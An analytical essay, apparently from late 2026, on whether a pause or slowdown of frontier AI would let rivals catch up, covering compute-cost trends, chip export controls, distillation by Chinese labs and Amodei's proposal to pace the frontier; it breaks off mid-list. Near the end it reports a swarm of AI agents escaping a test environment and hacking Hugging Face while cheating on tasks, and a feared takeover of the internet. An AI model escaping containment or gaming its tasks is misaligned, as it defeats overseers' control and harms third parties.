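Paul Christiano thought a pause by the United States alone would slow AI materially, because talent and hardware don't simply move to wherever the rules are loosest. But he expected catch-up growth to recover much of the lost progress over the long run, and considered it an open question whether that would be 10, 50 or 90 percent. After a six-month pause, recovering 10 percent would leave a lasting delay of more than five months, while recovering 90 percent would leave less than three weeks. He was ambivalent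 about such a pause, partly because he thought a year of delay would be worth much more later, and partly because he expected development to move to places less inclined to regulate it.

Two common objections to a pause are that progress would surge afterward, as in the overhang argument, and that rivals who hadn't paused would gain ground. Christiano's range also implies that a pause couldn't cause the worst of both, at least if the rebound happened in the labs that paused. If American labs made up 90 percent of the lost progress, there would be a sudden surge, but they would also recover most of their lead. If they made up only 10 percent, there would be little surge, but their rivals would keep nearly six months' gain.

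Barnett worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, became part of a permanent phase-out. He argued that an AI pause might be even harder to lift, because the overhang grows every year and gives people good reason to fear lifting it.

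A long pause also gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, technical progress could bring the cost back down within a decade. The authorities would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers in every country, and he thought that doing this for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. His argument implies that a long pause would either collapse, letting a great many people build advanced AI at about the same time, or hold, with one authority controlling the world's computing.

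Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, since international treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or because they don't work. Barnett replied that a ban on AI can't have exceptions, because banning it in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. They disagree less than it seems about how many contenders there would be. If Alexander is right that governments would be unwilling to enforce a ban harshly, a very long pause is more likely to end with many builders.

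### Who would hold the power

In one of the fullest recent treatments, Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI development but worries mainly that doing so internationally would concentrate power. The danger is smaller within one country. For example, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers continue to compete.

Rival states have no neutral regulator. To approve the next American model, inspectors would need to see how it works, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass the secrets on, perhaps to a hidden project in China. The leading country could accept this and lose its lead in methods, which would let its rivals catch up. The states could instead approve no new models, which Carlsmith thinks would be hard to sustain for decades. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else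 without showing them how its own models work. He fears this last option most, even if the country is a democracy.

He also worries that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, and thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this trade-off is real. But he notes that unrestrained AI development can concentrate power too, and that a slower pace would give societies more time to build checks on whoever holds it.

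*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, and they don't all change the number of contenders in the same direction. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or some parties to an agreement might secretly cheat, which would add contenders that are harder to detect. An exemption for national security would shift work from companies to the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Enforcement might require a control apparatus strong enough to push the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these outcomes.

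He also repeats the overhang argument, adding that methods would improve during a pause as well as hardware. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then no government could control who had them.

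## How followers caught up with GPT-4 and later models

A ceiling on capability lets followers catch up only if they keep improving while the leader waits. No leading lab has ever stopped, so nobody has measured this directly. But other developers have later matched each new frontier model, and how long they took to match GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how many would catch up during a halt, and how soon.

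The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 as released in March 2023 scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each of these two models, the table lists the first eight other developers to release a model that scored at least as high.

| | Matched GPT-4 | Matched GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Anthropic, after 12 months | Google, after 3 months |
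| 2nd | Google, 14 | Anthropic, 6 |
| 3rd | Meta, 16 | xAI, 6 |
| 4th | Mistral, 16 | Z.ai, 8 |
| 5th | Alibaba, 18 | Meta, 8 |
| 6th | Microsoft, 21 | Moonshot, 8 |
| 7th | xAI, 21 | Alibaba, 9 |
| 8th | DeepSeek, 21 | Thinking Machines, 11 |

It took 21 months for eight followers to match GPT-4, but only 11 months for eight to match GPT-5. DeepSeek became the ninth to match GPT-5 two weeks later. Alibaba, the first Chinese developer to match GPT-4, took a year and a half, while Z.ai matched GPT-5 in eight months.

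These dates are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90 percent range for GPT-4's score is 121 to 130, which includes the score of a model that Mistral released in February 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored three hundredths of a point below GPT-5. If it had scored that much higher, Anthropic would have matched GPT-5 in less than four months instead of six.

Other ways of counting give more followers. In December 2023 nobody had beaten GPT-4. A year later, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) counted 17 organisations besides OpenAI with models above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. They included Cohere, Tencent and Princeton University. Voters may reward a pleasant answer as well as a correct one, which could partly explain the higher count. Amazon, for example, was among the 17, but its best model at the time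 scored only 124 on Epoch's index.

Epoch AI has also counted models by the computing power used to train them. By June 2025 it had found 33 on roughly GPT-4's scale, from 12 developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft weren't among the 12, but all three had matched GPT-4's score, apparently with less computing power.

The number of developers close to the frontier hasn't grown in the same way. At the end of May 2024, four developers had a model within five points of the best one. In August 2026 only two did, OpenAI and Anthropic, though five had a model at least as good as the best one from six months earlier. More developers reach any fixed level over time, but few stay close to the frontier because the best models keep improving.

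### Why a halt would let more developers in

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, and the developer's methods turn those into a model with performance

p = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Cheaper chips raise *f*ₕ, and better methods raise *f*ₐ. As a result, a model of a given quality costs less to train every year, so more developers can afford to train it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model every year, which they call the performance effect.

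In their example, a rich lab, a medium-sized company and an individual all want a capability that none can yet afford. After one round of improvements, the lab can train a model that has it. The company can after a second round and the individual after a third, but by then the lab has gone well beyond it. Everyone benefits from both effects, but the lab reaches each new capability first because it spends the most.

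Followers can close the gap when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. The leader has almost nothing left to gain, while everyone else can still get closer to it. A halt at the frontier would work the same way, except that a rule would set the ceiling. Chips and methods would keep improving, so matching the frontier would keep getting cheaper, but the leader couldn't use its larger budget to train anything better.

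Progress in the best released models nearly halted in the year after GPT-4, with the top score on Epoch's index rising by only a third of a point between March 2023 and February 2024. By mid-May 2024, Google and Anthropic were both within about two points of OpenAI. In December, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, which put it more than seven points ahead of everyone else, but within ten weeks Anthropic had cut that lead to less than one point. OpenAI had kept developing models in 2023, so its lead in unreleased models may have shrunk less than its lead in public scores.

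Developers with equally good models can still differ in power. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader at the ceiling may still have the most customers and enough chips to run more copies of its model or run them faster. If a thousand copies can do more research than ten, a halt could leave one developer far more powerful than others whose AI is just as good.

Capabilities might also converge without a halt. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that returns to computing power diminish so much that cheap models will eventually approach the best ones. There is little sign of this so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that multiplying training compute by a given factor raises capability by about the same amount each time. A leader can therefore keep pulling ahead if it keeps multiplying its spending faster than its rivals do, although each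 step costs more than the last.

### What a billion-dollar model costs two years later

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of training an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. If the leader stops for two years, a follower can then match it for a ninth of the original cost, or about $110 million.

The threefold rate is common in the literature and roughly matches the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, but it now looks too low for this purpose because it covers only better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, these two trends cut the model's cost almost fourfold each year, so the $1 billion falls to about $66 million after two years.

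Newer estimates of progress in methods are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold, with a range from three to 40, when only the models with the most efficient methods are counted. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least computing power that any model has needed to reach a given level and estimates a 60-fold fall each year.

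| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Cost after two years, better methods only | Cost after two years, with cheaper chips too |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $111 million | $66 million |
| 6-fold | $28 million | $16 million |
| 9-fold | $12 million | $7 million |
| 60-fold | $280,000 | $160,000 |

Sixfold seems the most reasonable central estimate, which makes the corrected answer about $16 million instead of $110 million. It also shortens the catch-up times from the discussion of the six-month pause. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 15 months of improvements in methods to catch up, instead of a little over two years at the older rate.

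The 60-fold figure is probably too high for a halt, because it presumably includes what followers gain by learning from models already past the level in question. During a halt no such models would exist, at least in public. The figure also depends on weights for each level of capability, which were chosen by judgement.

DeepSeek's V3 is one real case to compare with these rates. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored seven points higher.

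All these figures cover only the final training run and leave out much of the cost, including experiments, data and people who know how to run a large cluster. Pilz and colleagues note that having the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Still, thousands of companies could raise $16 million, so during a two-year halt a lack of skill would probably limit the number of followers more than a lack of money would.

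Running a finished model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. By the end of 2024, Willison could run an open-weights model from Meta, about as good as GPT-4, on a two-year-old laptop.

### Would methods keep improving during a halt?

The example assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate after the frontier stops. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Since training runs were growing about fourfold a year, some of what looked like a steady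 flow of new ideas may have been older ideas working better at larger scale.

If that is right, a ceiling on training runs would slow progress in methods too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly found that the transformer cuts the computing power needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while some other well-known improvements save none in training. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

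This probably matters more for the leader than for its followers. A follower that trains with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can still increase that power a hundredfold before it reaches the ceiling, and benefit from the added scale. But it loses any new idea that someone would have found only by training beyond the ceiling.

Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that, given this continued improvement, governments would probably also need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and would face the problem Matthew Barnett described of policing ever smaller computers. Peter Barnett admits that limits on research would be hard to enforce, particularly inside secret state programmes.

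### How far behind followers are at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the count rises by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

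In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months and eight points behind the frontier since January, compared with three months and seven points in an earlier measurement. Epoch also reported that Chinese models, whether open or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other comparisons suggest that the gap has either almost closed or widened again. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, based on Stanford's annual AI Index. In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), pointed to the main index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The top ten models on that index all came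 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Percentage gaps like this are hard to interpret because they depend on the index. The scores Raschka uses also come from Artificial Analysis, but from an index the firm keeps fixed so that people can compare models over time. Kimi is 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2 on that index and 28 percent below it on the main index. Converting either gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same index have been rising.

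Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview when it came out in January 2025. On Epoch's index, R1 scores well above o1-preview, so the same method compares it with the full o1 and gives a lag of only 34 days. Followers also do better on some skills than on others. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trail by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

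Public tests may understate how far followers are behind. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four-month gap, the gap would be nearly eight months. Private tests can overstate the gap, because people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version.

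Revising a test can sharply change a model's ranking. Qi reports that Kimi fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when Artificial Analysis revised its main index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because people now want AI to do long, difficult tasks. I would add that a follower's lag on these tasks probably matters more for the transition than its lag on exam questions, because AI research consists of such tasks.

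The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Kimi K2.6 scored 151 on Epoch's index in April 2026. The first American model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153 five months earlier. A smooth line through the frontier models passes 151 at the end of August 2025, which makes the lag nearly eight months. Raschka's method, like the five-month figure, counts from the first model to reach the follower's score, so it tends to give shorter lags.

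All of these measures start from a public release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. Followers also have unreleased models, but if the leader holds its models back for longer than they do, its true lead is longer than public indexes show.

### Why the field can still thin out

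The cost of staying at the frontier rises even as the cost of matching an older model falls. According to figures in Pilz and colleagues' paper, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4, nearly a threefold rise each year. At that rate, a leader that spent $1 billion on a training run would spend almost $8 billion on one two years later. By then, another developer would need about $16 million to match the $1 billion model, and about 500 times as much to keep up with the leader.

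Few developers can pay for that. In October 2026 Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Leading developers also share less than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expected this secrecy to widen the gap, because new methods would then spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs.

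Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from six points a year before that. A developer seven months behind the frontier would have trailed by three or four points at the old pace and now trails by about eight.

AI may also be starting to speed up its own development, which would favour whoever has the best AI. Qi argues that followers used to gain from each stronger American model because they could learn from its outputs. American firms are now trying to block this while using the same models in their own research. In July 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) still thought it hard to tell how much AI was speeding up progress in methods. By Qi's account, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025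 as before, and that the company's own use of AI was probably the main reason.

It is not yet clear that this will leave followers behind. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) interviewed JS Denain of Epoch AI in September about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Denain didn't think the labs had published very strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent, though he was struck that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on its coding agent every month. Followers can also use AI in their research, and their models are only months behind.

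A halt on large training runs would stop the leaders from pulling ahead by spending more, but they could still use their existing models to search for better methods. Those models would be the best in the world until the followers caught up.

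## Chinese developers under chip controls and distillation

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to slow its followers, above all China, without slowing its own companies. The controls also affect how much progress Chinese developers could make if American developers slowed down. The less they need American chips, models and ideas, the more progress they could make.

### Four years of chip controls

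In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, avoided this requirement with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips. A year later the department restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 for the Chinese market. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

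The second Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (Political Wire, 2026) lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, which had let them rent chips they couldn't buy.

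The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day. The meeting was warm, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left their disputes over AI chips unresolved.

It is hard to tell whether the controls have lengthened the lag. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that time was American. The lag would probably have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

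Chinese developers have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. The chip controls don't explain all of that difference, because Chinese firms also earn far less. The essay tentatively concludes that the capability gap between the US and China hasn't changed much because the computing gap hasn't either. It predicts little narrowing over the next two or three years, since China can't quickly make enough chips of its own, but its forecast beyond that is much less certain.

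Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap is already growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would be longer than average but still within the range since 2023.

### What DeepSeek seemed to prove

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, with a paper that put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Commentators called R1 a Sputnik moment, and many concluded that the chip controls had failed. That spring, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, although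 the United States would still own far more chips.

Chinese developers didn't match their US rivals. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the think tank SCSP, estimates that the gap on Epoch's index was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, three points is less than three months of progress, and nine is almost eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later came within five points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

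DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success therefore showed that the first version of the controls still let Chinese developers buy good chips, but much less about how a developer would do without them.

R1 also came out at a good time for a follower. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, and the method saved so much computing power that early adopters gained a lot. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

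DeepSeek's paper excluded earlier research and experiments from its $5.6 million cost figure, and American security agencies later objected that the figure also left out data taken from American models. An article in Just Security a year after R1's release concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". By then, OpenAI had told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. So opinion moved from the view that chip controls didn't work to the view that DeepSeek had found a source of capability the controls didn't cover.

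### Home-grown and derived capability

Knowing how many months behind Chinese models are isn't enough to decide whether American companies can safely slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from American work. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), purchased training environments, espionage, people returning from American labs, and help from American models.

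If the leader slowed down, home-grown progress would carry on. Some of the derived kind would too:

| What Chinese developers use | Effect of an American slowdown |
|---|---|
| Their own chips, researchers and data | None |
| Smuggled or rented American chips | None, as long as Nvidia keeps making them |
| Outputs of American models | Existing models still teach, but stronger ones arrive later |
| Leaked or stolen methods | Old secrets still spread, but there are fewer new ones |
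| American models as research assistants | The help continues but improves more slowly |

Smuggled chips would be just as useful for training models if OpenAI stopped advancing. The effect of a slowdown on Chinese developers therefore depends on how much of their progress relies on new American work, which is only part of what tilmanr and Schaeffer count as derived. Even that part would take time to stop, because Chinese developers would first learn what they could from existing models and leaked methods.

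tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and because American companies could do something about it. It is also the part with the most public evidence.

### The dispute over distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. SCSP reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks in the spring of 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba.

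Anthropic also argued that people had misread these companies' progress as evidence against export controls. It said the progress depended in significant part on American models, and that copying on this scale needs advanced chips anyway. Anthropic has an interest in this reading because it competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, and it also produced the counts itself.

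On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers.

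Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. They say DeepSeek took material from twelve American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and most of the others also came out after R1. The models released after R1 may have contributed to later DeepSeek versions, but they can't have contributed to R1 itself, which alarmed investors in January 2025.

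American officials raised distillation with Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

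Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive question could be used repeatedly.

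### How much of the narrow gap it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP writes that "convergence does not establish causation". A model that learned from Claude and one that didn't may do equally well on the same test, so scores can't show whether distillation is the main reason.

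Epoch AI, which offers the most careful estimate, asks what could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Inventing better methods is unlikely to be enough, since testing them takes a lot of computing power and richer labs can test more. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leader can copy the follower's ideas too. Copying also takes time, since even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

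Distillation favours the follower more clearly. When DeepSeek trained smaller Alibaba models on R1's answers, the models reached their scores on difficult science questions with several times less computing power than those scores normally require, and the saving on mathematics was far larger. Evidence from broader sets of tests is patchy but also suggests severalfold savings. The essay's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

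If "several" means three to five, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, distillation saves a follower seven to eleven months of progress in methods, which is at least as long as the average lag. This conversion is very rough because much of the evidence comes from small models learning from larger ones, and savings on one kind of test may not carry over to others.

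The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, its 150,000 would total little more than one billion tokens. DeepSeek may have collected much more from OpenAI, but the Claude figures are not evidence that it depended heavily on Anthropic.

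### The sceptics' case

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) strongly disagrees that losing access to American models would greatly slow Chinese labs. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, argues that another model's answers mostly help to get training started. The large gains, in this view, come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. DeepSeek showed that another model's examples aren't strictly necessary by training one version of R1 to reason with reinforcement learning alone. That version worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd.

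A company that lost access could also replace the data. American labs pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese labs couldn't do the same. They prefer to learn from models because it is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, gives a less favorable account of the alternatives available now. It reports that China has no developed industry supplying such data, and that one team that tried local vendors found the quality poor. But it concludes that such an industry would be fairly easy to build, and that losing distillation would probably be only a temporary setback.

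Interconnected also argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation more than large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their other businesses. The accusation against Alibaba doesn't fit this well, since it involves more exchanges than the other three put together, though Alibaba may have copied a lot without needing to.

In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. It is still useful when developers extend a model to a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research physics. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and good open-weight models can replace it. If Lambert is right, keeping only the newest American models secret would harm followers less than one might expect.

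The security agencies say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on the model because there was too little time. scaling01 points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. That is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use some of them in the last stages of training, but probably too short for them to account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. If so, Moonshot came within five points of Fable 5 without much help from it, though earlier American models may have helped more.

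The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. Beren and Lambert both accept that training on other models' answers helps, and Epoch's author accepts that followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they do more than copy. The main uncertainty is how long Chinese developers would need to find substitutes for other models' answers. A setback of several months would matter a great deal during a six-month slowdown but hardly at all during a five-year one.

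### Borrowing from Chinese models

American developers borrow from Chinese ones as well. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American company and the eighth company to match GPT-5, trained the base of its Inkling model independently. But according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, it began the next stage with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It could legally use Kimi's outputs for this, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it to use theirs.

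This gives American capabilities a second way to spread. A Chinese company that distills Claude and publishes its own model's parameters passes some of Claude's capabilities to everyone else, including other American companies. The number of developers near the frontier can then grow both inside and outside the United States. Chinese labs also contribute their own ideas, such as DeepSeek's published work on cheaper training, which the leading American labs read too.

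Distillation can pass on faults as well as skills. Lambert explains that Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's text. Anthropic worries that models built by illicit distillation probably won't keep the restrictions that stop people from using the originals to develop weapons.

### If the leader slowed down

An American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too if they mostly copied American models, but if they mostly did their own research, they would keep their pace and close the gap. *America First*, an essay from mtslive, considers whether the United States could slow AI worldwide without a treaty, because Chinese labs that depend on American models couldn't take over the lead. The essay calls this idea speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release comes from American models.

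The evidence fits something between the two. Chinese labs gain a lot from American models, but they also do enough research to make progress without new ones. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down less, so the gap would shrink, though more slowly than if they were fully independent. Having fewer chips would also hold them back, since the United States has about nine times as much computing power.

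The more followers rely on copying, the more secrecy would help the leader keep its lead. If American companies kept developing new models but stopped releasing them, Chinese companies would lose the best new models to distill from while the Americans moved further ahead. But this wouldn't slow the frontier, so nobody would gain time to make AI safe. To gain that time and keep their lead, American companies would have to slow their research and keep its results from leaking. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead can't be relied on while rivals can steal models and methods, and suggests using a slower period to improve security.

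The timing of a crackdown on distillation matters too. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Interconnected has suggested that letting some distillation continue might help keep a competitor behind. If American companies block it years before they slow down, Chinese companies will have time to build their own supply of data, so the slowdown will affect them less. Blocking it just before the slowdown would leave them less time to adapt, but they would keep gaining from every new American model until then.

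## The 2026 proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that all American AI companies slow down, which made it a practical question whether they could do so without losing to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished pacing from a pause. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

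### What led to it

Anthropic had raised the idea in June. The company warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years and called on the major labs to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) shows the post with 172 million views. Coxon also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and according to the Council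 on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the head of alignment science at Anthropic echoed the warning. Amodei's essay came out that weekend.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

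He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

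### Three steps and the American lead

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and reports incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
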